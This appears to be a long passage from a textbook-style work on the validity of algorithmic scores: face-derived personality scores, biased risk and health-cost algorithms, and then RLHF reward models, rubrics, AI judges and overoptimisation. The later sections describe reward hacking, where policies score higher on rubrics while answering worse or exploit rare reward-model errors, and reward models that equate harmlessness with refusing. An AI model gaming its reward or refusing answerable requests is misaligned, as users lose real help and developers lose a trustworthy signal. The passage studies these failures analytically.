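A photo score that measured only whether a face looks confident, and nothing about personality, would still predict pay if recruiters preferred confident-looking people. Controlling for grades wouldn't remove the relation, because recruiters see the candidate as well as the transcript. The 2026 version of the study adds that graduates earn more when the traits scored from their photos suit their occupation. Recruiters could also produce that result by steering people who look outgoing into sales and paying more to those whose appearance suits the job.

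Guenzel and colleagues control for attractiveness and race, which should remove some of the effect of employers' reactions to a face. But a face can look competent or warm without being attractive. The researchers treat how others perceive a person's personality as a separate question and leave the mechanism to other researchers, though they list some possibilities, including genes and hormones that affect both face and character, and the way people treat someone with a certain kind of face. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*, an article from the business school of two of the researchers, acknowledges that facial features plausibly correlate with how other people perceive someone.

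Other researchers claim to measure only the impression a person makes. The University of Cambridge describes a study that scored financial analysts' LinkedIn photographs for the first impressions they give. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing You at First Glance*, likewise set out to infer "apparent" personality rather than intrinsic traits. An AI model can reproduce such impressions without detecting the trait itself. Yonemitsu and Imano (2026), in *Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect*, found that generative AI consistently rated attractive faces higher for intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability.

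An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by asking viewers how outgoing, organised or anxious each face looks. If the photo score no longer predicted pay once the analysis included those ratings, it was probably reflecting impressions of the face. The investigator could also test whether the score predicts outcomes decided by people who never see the face, such as anonymously marked exams. The weak correlations with grades don't show which explanation is right, because the score shares so little variation with the questionnaire that any correlation produced by personality could hardly be strong.

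Giving the graduates a personality test would provide more direct evidence. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objects that none of them took one, and Knowledge at Wharton agrees. However, in the part of the talk about the leading business schools, slides by Guenzel and colleagues compare the scores with survey results for 544 men and 380 women. The average correlation was 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women, or about 3 per cent of the variation. Unless the survey was very poor, personality therefore can't be the main thing these scores reflect.

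The correlations among the photo scores are another reason for doubt. Conscientiousness correlates 0.70 with extraversion and 0.64 with openness in men, but 0.03 and −0.31 in women. It seems unlikely that personality is organised so differently in the two sexes. The algorithm's developers trained separate networks on men's and women's faces, which is a simpler explanation. Checking the scores against Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits show the same pattern of correlations whatever the method would have revealed this problem without any data on pay.

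Guenzel and colleagues defend the scores by noting that conscientiousness and extraversion go with higher pay for men in their data, as they go with better job performance in earlier research with questionnaires. They also compared two photographs of each of 273 people, taken eight years apart on average, and found that the scores were fairly stable, so they don't just reflect one day's lighting or hairstyle. But a face that looks confident at 28 may still look confident at 36, so this stability doesn't show whether the scores measure personality or the impression a face gives.

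Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, criticised the underlying algorithm before this study appeared. They don't dispute that such programs find real patterns in photographs, only what those patterns mean. For example, in a study that predicted political views from faces, the most important features were those that change when someone tilts their head. Guenzel and colleagues control for glasses, facial expression and blurriness, but they don't list head tilt as a control.

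Guenzel and colleagues don't advocate using the scores to choose employees, and describe the method as "statistical discrimination in its most fundamental form". They note that even if a company adjusted the scores to give equal results by race and sex, it would still be rejecting one white man rather than another because of his face. People who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit for it, since their faces wouldn't change. A practical objection is that if the scores predict pay because employers like certain faces, a company that hires by them is copying other employers' taste.

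### A risk that nobody observes

A graduate has a salary, even if the researchers had to estimate it, but no record shows an individual defendant's risk. Developers can therefore check a risk score only across a group. The score is *calibrated* if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people given a 30 per cent risk go on to have the recorded outcome.

Many different scores can pass this test. Suppose police re-arrest 100 of 1,000 released defendants. A program that gives everyone a score of 10 per cent is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to release. A second program is also calibrated if it gives 15 per cent to the 500 youngest defendants, of whom police re-arrest 75, and 5 per cent to the other 500, of whom they re-arrest 25. The first program gives a 22-year-old in the younger group 10 per cent, and the second gives the same person 15 per cent. A third, which also considered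 previous convictions, might give 4 per cent. No observation of that person could show which score is right. The second program is more useful than the first because it separates people better by risk.

The recorded outcome is a bigger problem. Suppose the courts release 1,000 defendants in each of two areas, Northside and Southside, and a fifth of each group reoffends. Police catch half of the reoffenders in Northside, which has more officers, and a quarter of them in Southside.

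| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of them whom police catch | 50% | 25% |
| People re-arrested | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Score calibrated to re-arrest | 10% | 5% |

The score matches the records in both areas and rates people from Northside as twice as risky as people from Southside, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. A judge who detained everyone with a score above 8 per cent would jail all the defendants from Northside and none from Southside. Records from another 100,000 people would only confirm the scores.

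Suppose the developer removes the area from the calculation, so that everyone gets 7.5 per cent. The score now looks worse against the arrest records, because it is too low for Northside and too high for Southside. Yet it correctly treats the two areas alike. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws on work by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel to make the same point about neighbourhoods. Knowing that someone lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood improves a prediction of re-arrest, but wrongly suggests that the person is more likely to commit a crime. An overseer who approves each new input because it improves measured accuracy could therefore make the score worse at predicting what it is supposed to predict.

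If the developer knew the detection rates, they could divide each area's arrest rate by its detection rate to estimate how many people reoffend. With detection rates of 50 per cent in Northside and 25 per cent in Southside, the arrest rates of 10 and 5 per cent both give a true rate of 20 per cent. Nobody knows the detection rates exactly, but the developer can try several. If police catch the same share of reoffenders in both areas, people from Northside are twice as likely to reoffend. If police catch 60 per cent in Northside and 20 per cent in Southside, the true rates are about 17 and 25 per cent, and Southside has the higher risk. The arrest records fit all these possibilities. Surveys of crime victims can narrow the range because they include unreported crimes, although victims often don't know who the offender was.

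*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis whenever developers can't avoid using a proxy. In its example, a firm wants to hire good employees, so it trains a model to predict performance reviews from CVs. If managers underrate women, a model that predicts the reviews equally well for men and women can pass a fairness test while reproducing the managers' bias.

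### When cost stood in for illness

The best-documented case of a flawed outcome label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick out patients who needed extra care. The algorithm, which affected millions of people, predicted each patient's health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

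At the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles were referred to their doctor for a decision. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. They found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

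The cause was a difference in spending per condition. Over the whole sample, Black patients cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but they also had more active conditions (1.9 on average compared with 1.2). That works out at about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Unequal access to care had kept their costs low for a given level of illness, and the algorithm treated those low costs as a sign of good health.

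To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by repeatedly replacing a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

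Checking the score against the hospital's bills would have missed the problem, because cost looked like an effective proxy by some measures of accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the score with patients' diagnoses, which were closer to what the score was supposed to measure. But *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that doctors underdiagnose patients who get substandard care. If that happened here, counting diagnoses would understate how much sicker the Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues also used laboratory results such as blood sugar, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a patient still has to get the test.

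Health need was itself a stand-in for how much a patient would benefit from the programme. The hospital wanted to offer it to the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the sickest. But an extra appointment may not help some very ill patients. Finding out who benefits requires a different kind of study, because nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without the help.

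### Acting on a score changes the outcome

All these comparisons become harder once people act on the score. Suppose a college uses a model to flag 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without help. The college gives all 100 a tutor, which halves the number who leave. At the end of the year 70 of the flagged students are still enrolled, 30 of them because of the tutoring. An evaluator might count all 70 flags as false, although those 30 were correct. If the developer retrains the model on that year's records, the new model may give similar students lower risk scores. The college would then stop tutoring many of them, and more would leave.

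Acting on a score can also make a poor score look good. If parole officers visit high scorers every week and low scorers every three months, they will discover more broken rules among the high scorers, even if both groups behave alike.

When a score leads to a refusal, there is no outcome to check the score against. A bank that rejects everyone with a credit score below 40 never learns which of them would have repaid. A court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial can't learn whether the defendant would have missed it, and a hospital that sends home every nurse with a high stress score can't learn how those nurses would have worked. An evaluator who counts every refusal as correct is assuming the scores were right instead of testing them.

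The simplest solution is to test the score before anyone acts on it, as the hospital did when it kept its scores hidden for months. Once the score is in use, the bank can approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This costs money, but it lets the bank keep checking whether its refusals are justified. A court can't release dangerous people at random, and a college shouldn't withhold help that it knows to be effective. But if the college has more flagged students than tutors, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets a tutor, and it creates a comparison group.

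Such a lottery also shows who benefits. Suppose the college includes students at every level of risk and gets these results.

| Predicted risk | Drop out without a tutor | Drop out with a tutor | Students kept per 100 tutored |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Low | 5% | 4% | 1 |

The model predicts very well which students will drop out, but a college with 100 tutors would keep three times as many students by helping those at medium risk as by helping those at highest risk. Perhaps the students at highest risk are leaving because they have run out of money, which a tutor can't fix. Liu and colleagues distinguish choosing people by predicted risk from choosing them by the expected effect of the help. These methods can select different people even when the prediction is accurate.

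To learn whether the score improves decisions, the hospital has to randomise access to the score. Randomising whole wards is better than randomising individual nurses, because a manager who sees scores for half the nurses on a ward may start treating all of them differently. The hospital should count errors by all nurses on those wards, since sending one nurse home leaves the others with more work.

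If managers insist that every ward eventually get the scores, the hospital can introduce them in stages. With 12 wards, three chosen at random might start each month. For the first three months, the hospital can compare wards that have the scores with wards that are still waiting. A flu outbreak would affect both groups, whereas in a before-and-after comparison it could hide the benefit of the scores or make them look harmful. This rollout can't detect effects that take a year to appear, because every ward has the scores from the fourth month. Twelve wards may also be too few to detect a small improvement.

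Even a successful trial doesn't show that the watch measures strain. Wards might make fewer errors because the scores prompted managers to talk to their nurses. The hospital could test this with another group of wards, where managers get no scores but ask every nurse at the start of the shift how they are coping. If errors fall just as much there, the hospital can save the cost of the watches.

### Do harmful consequences make a score less valid?

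Suppose the watch gives high scores to nurses who use an asthma inhaler, because the drug speeds up the heart, and the hospital cancels their shifts. The nurses lose pay through no fault of their own. Theorists agree that this is bad but disagree about whether it makes the score less valid.

Messick held that anyone judging the validity of a score has to examine its consequences, including unintended ones. But harm counts against validity, in Messick's view, only when it comes from a fault in the measurement, such as construct-irrelevant variance. The harm to the asthmatic nurses clearly counts, since their scores partly reflect a drug. Critics such as Cizek, who separates the meaning of a score from its use, would also find fault with the watch. The lost pay led someone to check it, but for these critics the evidence against it is that the inhaler raises the score, which would be true even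 if nobody had lost a shift.

The two sides differ more when the measurement is sound. If a hospital used an accurate watch to choose whom to dismiss, critics of Messick would call the score valid and the dismissals unjust. The measurement would also pass Messick's test. But people who, like Shepard, define validity as support for both interpretation and use would say the score is not valid for deciding whom to dismiss.

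A good practical reason to include use in the definition of validity is that a company then has to say which uses it has tested. Otherwise, a company that advertises its watch as "validated" may leave buyers to assume that this covers whatever they plan to do with it. The broader definition also suits risk scores, which courts commission for a particular decision and which have little other purpose.

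The objection to judging a score's validity by its consequences is that this mixes a factual question with a moral one. If validity depended on consequences, a thermometer would become less valid when an employer began using it to dismiss people with a fever, though its readings would be the same as before. Two people who agreed about everything the thermometer does could still disagree about its validity because they disagreed about whether the dismissals were fair. Good consequences cause a similar problem. A watch meant to measure nurses' strain might reduce errors even if it displayed random numbers, because it prompted managers to talk to their nurses, but nobody would say it measured strain.

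The cases in this section can be described in terms of either validity or use. The health algorithm predicted cost reasonably well but was a biased measure of need, so both sides can fault the claim that it measured need. Guenzel and colleagues raise an ethical objection to judging people by features they can't easily change, which would apply to the Photo Big 5 even if it measured personality perfectly. Calling that objection a matter of validity or of use doesn't weaken it.

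Some consequences count against validity on either view because they change what the score measures. Nurses who lose shifts over high scores have a reason to breathe slowly before a reading or lend their watch to a calmer colleague. The score would then depend partly on how much each nurse needs the money. Evidence the hospital collected before it began cancelling shifts would no longer show what the scores mean, so the hospital would have to compare the scores with the nurses' own reports again and keep those reports confidential.

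## What a reward model measures

A chatbot's developers rarely find out whether an answer helped anyone, so they ask people which of two answers is better and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The model gives any answer a score. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a chatbot to write answers that score higher, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

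### From choices to scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers collect the choices. A chatbot writes two answers to each of a set of prompts, such as "How many of these tablets can I take in a day?" Raters read detailed instructions, then mark their choice, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it. The chosen answer can be wrong. If one answer gives ten times the safe dose and the other gives twice the safe dose, a rater who picks the second has chosen well, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

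The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into one number. Developers fit it with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

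P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. For each pair, the training loss is:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

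The fitted difference therefore reflects how many raters prefer an answer, which can differ greatly from how much better the answer is. If 99 of 100 raters reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the fitted difference is 4.6 points. If only 73 of 100 raters notice that another answer gives a dangerous dose, and the other 27 choose it, the difference is one point. Developers can correct for this by using the strength of each preference. According to Lambert, Meta did so for Llama 2 but dropped the method for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

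### What the choices cannot fix

Raters nearly always compare answers to the same prompt, and the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same number to every score for one prompt therefore changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Here are two prompts with two answers each:

| Answer | Score | Score after adding 3 to both tax answers |
|---|---|---|
| Painkiller question, answer A | 4 | 4 |
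| Painkiller question, answer B | 2 | 2 |
| Tax question, answer C | 1 | 4 |
| Tax question, answer D | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In both columns, the model predicts that 88 per cent of raters will prefer A to B and that 62 per cent will prefer C to D. No number of further choices between A and B or between C and D could show which column is right. But a company that releases only answers scoring at least 3 would release only A under the first column, and A, C and D under the second.

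The added number doesn't matter if the company only wants the best of several answers to one prompt. Some training methods also remove it by subtracting the average score of the answers to the same prompt. It does matter when a company uses one cut-off for all prompts, or compares its chatbot's helpfulness on medical and tax questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Likewise, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if raters never compare answers across two subjects, the data give no basis for comparing scores between them.

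Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much this matters when developers select answers across many prompts. They used the *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset, in which people rated answers individually for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts with four answers each. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the differences between its answers, while another learned only the differences. Each model then picked the top-scoring 30 per cent of all the answers to 1,123 new prompts.

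The larger model that had learned only differences put 76.1 per cent of pairs from the same prompt in the right order, compared with 75.3 per cent for the model that had also learned the averages. But the answers selected by the differences-only model were rated 0.12 points lower on average. The smaller models showed the same pattern. The differences are small, but a developer relying on the usual benchmarks, which test only pairs, would have picked the worse model for this job.

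In practice, the level of a reward model's scores for a prompt isn't arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six published reward models, which selected answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. When they subtracted each model's average score for other answers to the same prompt, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six were trained on paired choices, so their scores contained useful information about the prompts even though the loss did not require it. This is probably because the same network scores every prompt, so features that raise an answer's score on one prompt also raise scores on others. Some of the six may also have been trained on HelpSteer's data.

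A fixed cut-off is still risky. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 46 to 60 per cent in the later dataset from *HelpSteer2* (2024). Some of that increase may reflect better answers, because stronger models wrote the later ones. But differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores on HelpSteer2, and for almost none of the variation in the human ratings. AI judges had the same problem, although they rate single answers and don't use the Bradley-Terry loss. Differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 46 per cent of the variation in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores and 50 per cent in Claude Haiku 5.5's.

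### Three meanings of "helpful"

Even if a reward model predicted every rater's choice correctly, it would still be unclear what its score means. Calling an answer helpful could mean that raters chose it, that the user would endorse it on reflection, or that it serves the user's goal. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to write an essay that is due tomorrow. Raters may choose the most polished essay, which also serves the student's goal of handing something in. But the student may later wish that the chatbot had helped them write the essay themselves.

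The simplest option is to define helpfulness as whatever raters choose. The score is then valid by definition as long as it predicts their choices, which a developer can test on choices kept out of the training data. This definition also keeps developers from imposing their own idea of what is good for people. It suits matters of taste, such as the tone of a birthday poem, because it is hard to think of a better standard for them. People can also often recognise a good answer even when they couldn't write one or explain what makes it good.

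However, what raters choose depends on who they are, what instructions they receive and how the screen presents the answers. Their choices may not fit a single score per answer. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these choices best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50 per cent split for every pair, although every pair actually splits two to one.

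In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that all ratings express preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and sometimes answered almost at random when asked again months later. People also form preferences on the spot, and may choose one option but rate the other higher. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Some of those changes may be chance, since removing any raters will change the result of some close votes.

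An inconsistent rater may still have a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on those choices. They object to treating choices the same way when people have no preference at all or are responding to something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. They also think the usual assumptions are reasonable for many comparisons in which one answer is clearly better.

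Consistency can hide a different problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each can be perfectly consistent, and a reward model fitted to all their choices will mix three constructs in proportions that depend on who happened to be rating. A developer might respond to the disagreement by building a personalised reward model for each rater, when the better remedy is to rewrite the instructions. (Some disagreement may also come from raters who would accept either answer but have to choose one.)

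The most serious objection to the definition is that people can choose an answer because they don't know it is wrong. If most raters miss a false dosage and prefer the answer that contains it, that dangerous answer is by definition the more helpful one. A defender could count only the choices of people who know the facts, but that would replace what raters actually chose with something closer to what users would endorse on reflection. Nobody can reflect on everything, but developers can approximate that standard by showing raters a fact-check and asking them to choose again.

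Judging answers by the user's goal avoids some of this, because other people can often check whether a goal was met. But users don't always state their goals, and sometimes have goals that nobody should help with. A company can reasonably choose any of the three meanings, as long as it claims only the one it has tested.

### Helpfulness and neighbouring qualities

The methods psychologists use for other constructs can show whether a helpfulness score differs from scores for correctness, length and so on. The two HelpSteer datasets include human ratings of five qualities. These are the correlations with helpfulness:

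| Rated quality | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

In *HelpSteer2*, the raters clearly distinguished helpfulness from verbosity, and their helpfulness ratings had a correlation of only 0.08 with answer length. This is good evidence that the ratings measure something other than verbosity or length, although a reward model trained on them could still favour long answers.

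The correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 is 0.94, which is suspiciously high. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of the average of three HelpSteer2 raters at 0.73. If the errors in the two ratings were unrelated, the highest correlation to expect would be √0.73, or about 0.85, even if the correctness ratings had no random error. The errors are therefore probably related, as they would be if a rater who overrated an answer's correctness also overrated its helpfulness. This means the ratings can't show whether helpfulness and correctness are one quality or the raters failed to separate them.

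Some developers train a reward model with a separate output for each quality. This makes a score easier to inspect, but it doesn't guarantee that each output measures what its name suggests. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines an overall preference score with such outputs and assumes that the overall score and the separate outputs are positively correlated. That is plausible for helpfulness and correctness, but other qualities may be only weakly related to each other. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) split a reward model into many components and compared which ones mattered for different kinds of task. The patterns for storytelling and humour had a correlation of about 0.87, while those for many other pairs of tasks were nearly unrelated.

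A reward model can also choose answers well on average without having learned about every quality. Huo, Wang and colleagues (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025) froze existing reward models and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, correct answers from incorrect ones, and so on. The classifier for the reward model UltraRM-13B was right about helpfulness 74.5 per cent of the time, but about harmlessness only 54.5 per cent of the time. The classifier for a different reward model was right about harmlessness 90.9 per cent of the time.

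A high figure is harder to interpret, because a classifier may find information that the reward model doesn't use in its score. Accuracy on complexity was also identical for several of the models, at 90.9 per cent. That could happen if the classifier gave nearly every answer the same label, so we may learn little about the models from those figures.

### When "harmless" means "refuses"

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on a public dataset with separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some models learned from one kind of choice and some from both. On a test where the right response was to refuse, the models trained only on harmlessness choices picked the refusal 99 per cent of the time. On its companion test, where the right response was to answer, they picked the answer only 6 per cent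 of the time. Their scores therefore measured refusal, but someone who tested them only on dangerous requests would have thought they measured harmlessness very well.

The helpfulness models had a comparable fault. They did well on ordinary pairs of answers, choosing the better one 87 per cent of the time on one easy test, but they were right only 21 to 41 per cent of the time on four tests where the worse answer looked more helpful than it was. The harmlessness models were right 64 to 74 per cent of the time on those four, which Tanwar and Atanasova attribute to greater robustness against misleading answers. But they were right only 18 per cent of the time on the easy test, so they may simply have preferred answers that looked less helpful, which is correct only when the worse answer looks more helpful.

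The models trained on both kinds of choice correctly answered 57 per cent of the helpfulness questions and 62 per cent of the harmlessness questions that at least one single-purpose model had got right. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that the two aims interfere with each other. Part of the shortfall comes from how they calculated it. If one model nearly always refuses and another nearly always answers, one of them will be right about almost everything, and no single model could match that without judging each request well.

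More direct evidence comes from inside the models. Nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness were also among those most active for harmlessness. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a helpfulness model into a mixed model moved the mixed model's choices one way, and copying it from a harmlessness model moved them the other way. Larger models might have room to keep the two qualities separate, but a single score for both still contains a decision about how much harm to accept for how much help, and the developer should make that decision openly.

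### Ratings of helpfulness and the user's goal

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, looked for answers that are kind but don't help. Suppose someone has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One chatbot tells them to take their time and lean on friends. Another acknowledges the fear, then tells them to apply for unemployment benefit today and work out their monthly spending. Ariel and Laban tell such answers apart with a *deletion test*, in which a rater mentally removes every purely supportive sentence and judges whether the rest is still a complete answer. When the person only wants comfort, the test is reversed, and unrequested advice counts as the failure.

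Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 answers from 18 models on qualities including *goal fidelity*, a 0-to-3 rating of how far an answer advances what the user asked for. Two people recruited online then scored 191 of the answers with the same rubric and rated how helpful each answer seemed. Their helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.42 with Ariel and Laban's goal fidelity scores.

Helpfulness ratings and goal fidelity are related, which Ariel and Laban read as support for their rubric because it shows that goal fidelity matters to ordinary readers. But the two share only about 18 per cent of their variation, so helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute for checking whether an answer serves the user's goal. The raters could recognise goal fidelity when asked about it directly. Using the rubric, they agreed almost perfectly with Ariel and Laban, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for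 near misses) of 0.89.

Random error is unlikely to explain why the correlation between helpfulness and goal fidelity is only 0.42. If they were the same quality, and the goal fidelity scores had a reliability of about 0.9, the reliability of the helpfulness ratings would have to be as low as about 0.2 to produce that correlation. One reason for the low correlation may be that the rubric ignores factual errors. A detailed but false answer can get full marks for goal fidelity, while a rater who spotted the error would rightly call it unhelpful. The sample also contained far more failures than ordinary conversations do, so the correlation could differ in everyday use.

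Agreeableness is also distinct from putting comfort in place of help. In a further test, two people scored 80 answers for both qualities. They found 28 answers that flattered or went along with the user, six that put comfort in place of help, and only three that did both. Most of the agreeable answers therefore still contained practical help, though six cases of comfort replacing help are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two qualities.

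Choices between answers can still contain a good deal of information about goals. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo 2 from successive stages of training, using scenarios where a distressed person faced a practical obstacle. The version trained to imitate example answers failed in 52 per cent of the scenarios. After further training on preferences, the model failed in 14 per cent.

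### Rubrics in place of choices

A developer can also write down what a good answer must contain. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method. Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights, some for desirable features and some for faults. An AI model decides which criteria apply to an answer, and the score is:

score = (weights of desirable features present + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

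Suppose the rubric for the painkiller question gives 4 points for the correct maximum dose, 2 for a warning about alcohol, 2 for saying when to see a doctor, 1 for plain language and 1 for a friendly tone. An answer that gives a false dose but meets every other criterion scores 6 out of 10, while a blunt answer in plain language that gives only the correct dose scores 5. Another odd result of the formula is that a blank answer gets credit for avoiding every fault a rubric lists.

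*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that medical models trained on scores added up this way covered more criteria, but gave answers that were less appropriate by doctors' standards than those of the untrained model. Changing only how the scores were combined, and not the wording of the criteria, had a large effect on the problem. The proposed remedy is to group the criteria into dimensions that an answer must satisfy as a whole, so that a friendly tone can't make up for a wrong dose.

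Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a different remedy from educational testing. They treat the criteria like exam questions and estimate one underlying quality from the whole pattern of results, giving more weight to criteria that distinguish well between the answers. This scored 1.7 points higher on average than simply adding up the criteria. But the method assumes that all the criteria are signs of one quality, which is doubtful for helpfulness. A correct dose is part of what makes the answer helpful rather than a sign of it, much as a high salary is part of socioeconomic status in Borsboom's example. If nearly every answer gives the correct dose, that criterion hardly distinguishes between them, so the method gives it little weight even though it matters most.

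A rubric makes the definition of helpfulness visible, so a pharmacist can object to a criterion or its weight. But people can still choose the wrong criteria or weights, and the model that checks the criteria can make mistakes. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore tests each rubric before using it. For rewritten search queries, a rubric has to reproduce the experts' preference order, and its scores have to track human labels of search result quality. The second test is more valuable because it compares the rubric with an outcome. Other developers have a model write the rubrics. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both the model that writes the rubric and the judge that applies it learn from people's choices between answers, so doubts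 about what those choices mean apply to the rubrics too.

### AI judges in place of raters

An AI judge can replace the raters. It is cheaper and can explain its verdicts, but the meaning of "helpful" then depends on the judge's prompt and on what its developer trained it to prefer. Its explanations can also be flawed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' criticisms of answers with criticisms that people had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the same answer as people but gave flawed reasons in 26 and 34 per cent of cases respectively. This hardly ever happened with mathematics problems, which are much harder to get right by guessing than a choice between two answers.

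Wang and colleagues then trained judges to match people's criticisms as well as their choices, which made the judges' choices more accurate. But the method depends on how complete those criticisms are, because it would count a judge's good reason as flawed if nobody had written it down. For example, if the human critic complained about an answer's tone but missed a false dosage, a judge that rejected the answer only because of the dosage would get no credit for its reason.

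## What happens when a reward score is optimised

Developers usually test a reward score on ordinary answers, then use it to find or produce unusual ones. Suppose a reward model ranks typical answers about painkillers well, but gives a very high score to the rare answer that cites an invented clinical trial. The fault hardly affects a test on 500 typical answers, so the test result is correct for answers of that kind. But if a company generates 1,000 answers to each question and releases the one with the highest score, the released answers are no longer typical, and one may well cite an invented trial.

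### How much of a high score is real

Assume that an answer's score is its quality plus an error, that the two are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average may be better than average, overrated, or a bit of both. Because quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of the 2 points on average. A company that selects answers scoring 2 points higher therefore gains 1 point of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for errors that average zero is:

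expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The fraction is the score's reliability, as long as biases that recur on every run are counted as error. If the errors had three times the variance of quality, the fraction would be a quarter, and only half a point of the 2 points would be real.

Under these assumptions, the company gains less than the scores suggest, but stricter selection always helps. Stricter selection no longer always helps if the reward model makes a rare, extreme error. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the reward model score the answer 20 points above average, whatever its quality.

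| Answers to choose from | Quality gained without the phrase | Chance that at least one answer has the phrase | Quality gained with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | Nearly 100% | 0.0 |

With 100 answers, the phrase does little harm, and a developer who tested the system with that number would probably approve it. With 10,000, the company almost always releases an answer containing the phrase, and such answers are on average no better than ones picked at random.

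Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as the value rises. Extreme values are then rare, but not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens when errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails. As the cut-off for selecting answers rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

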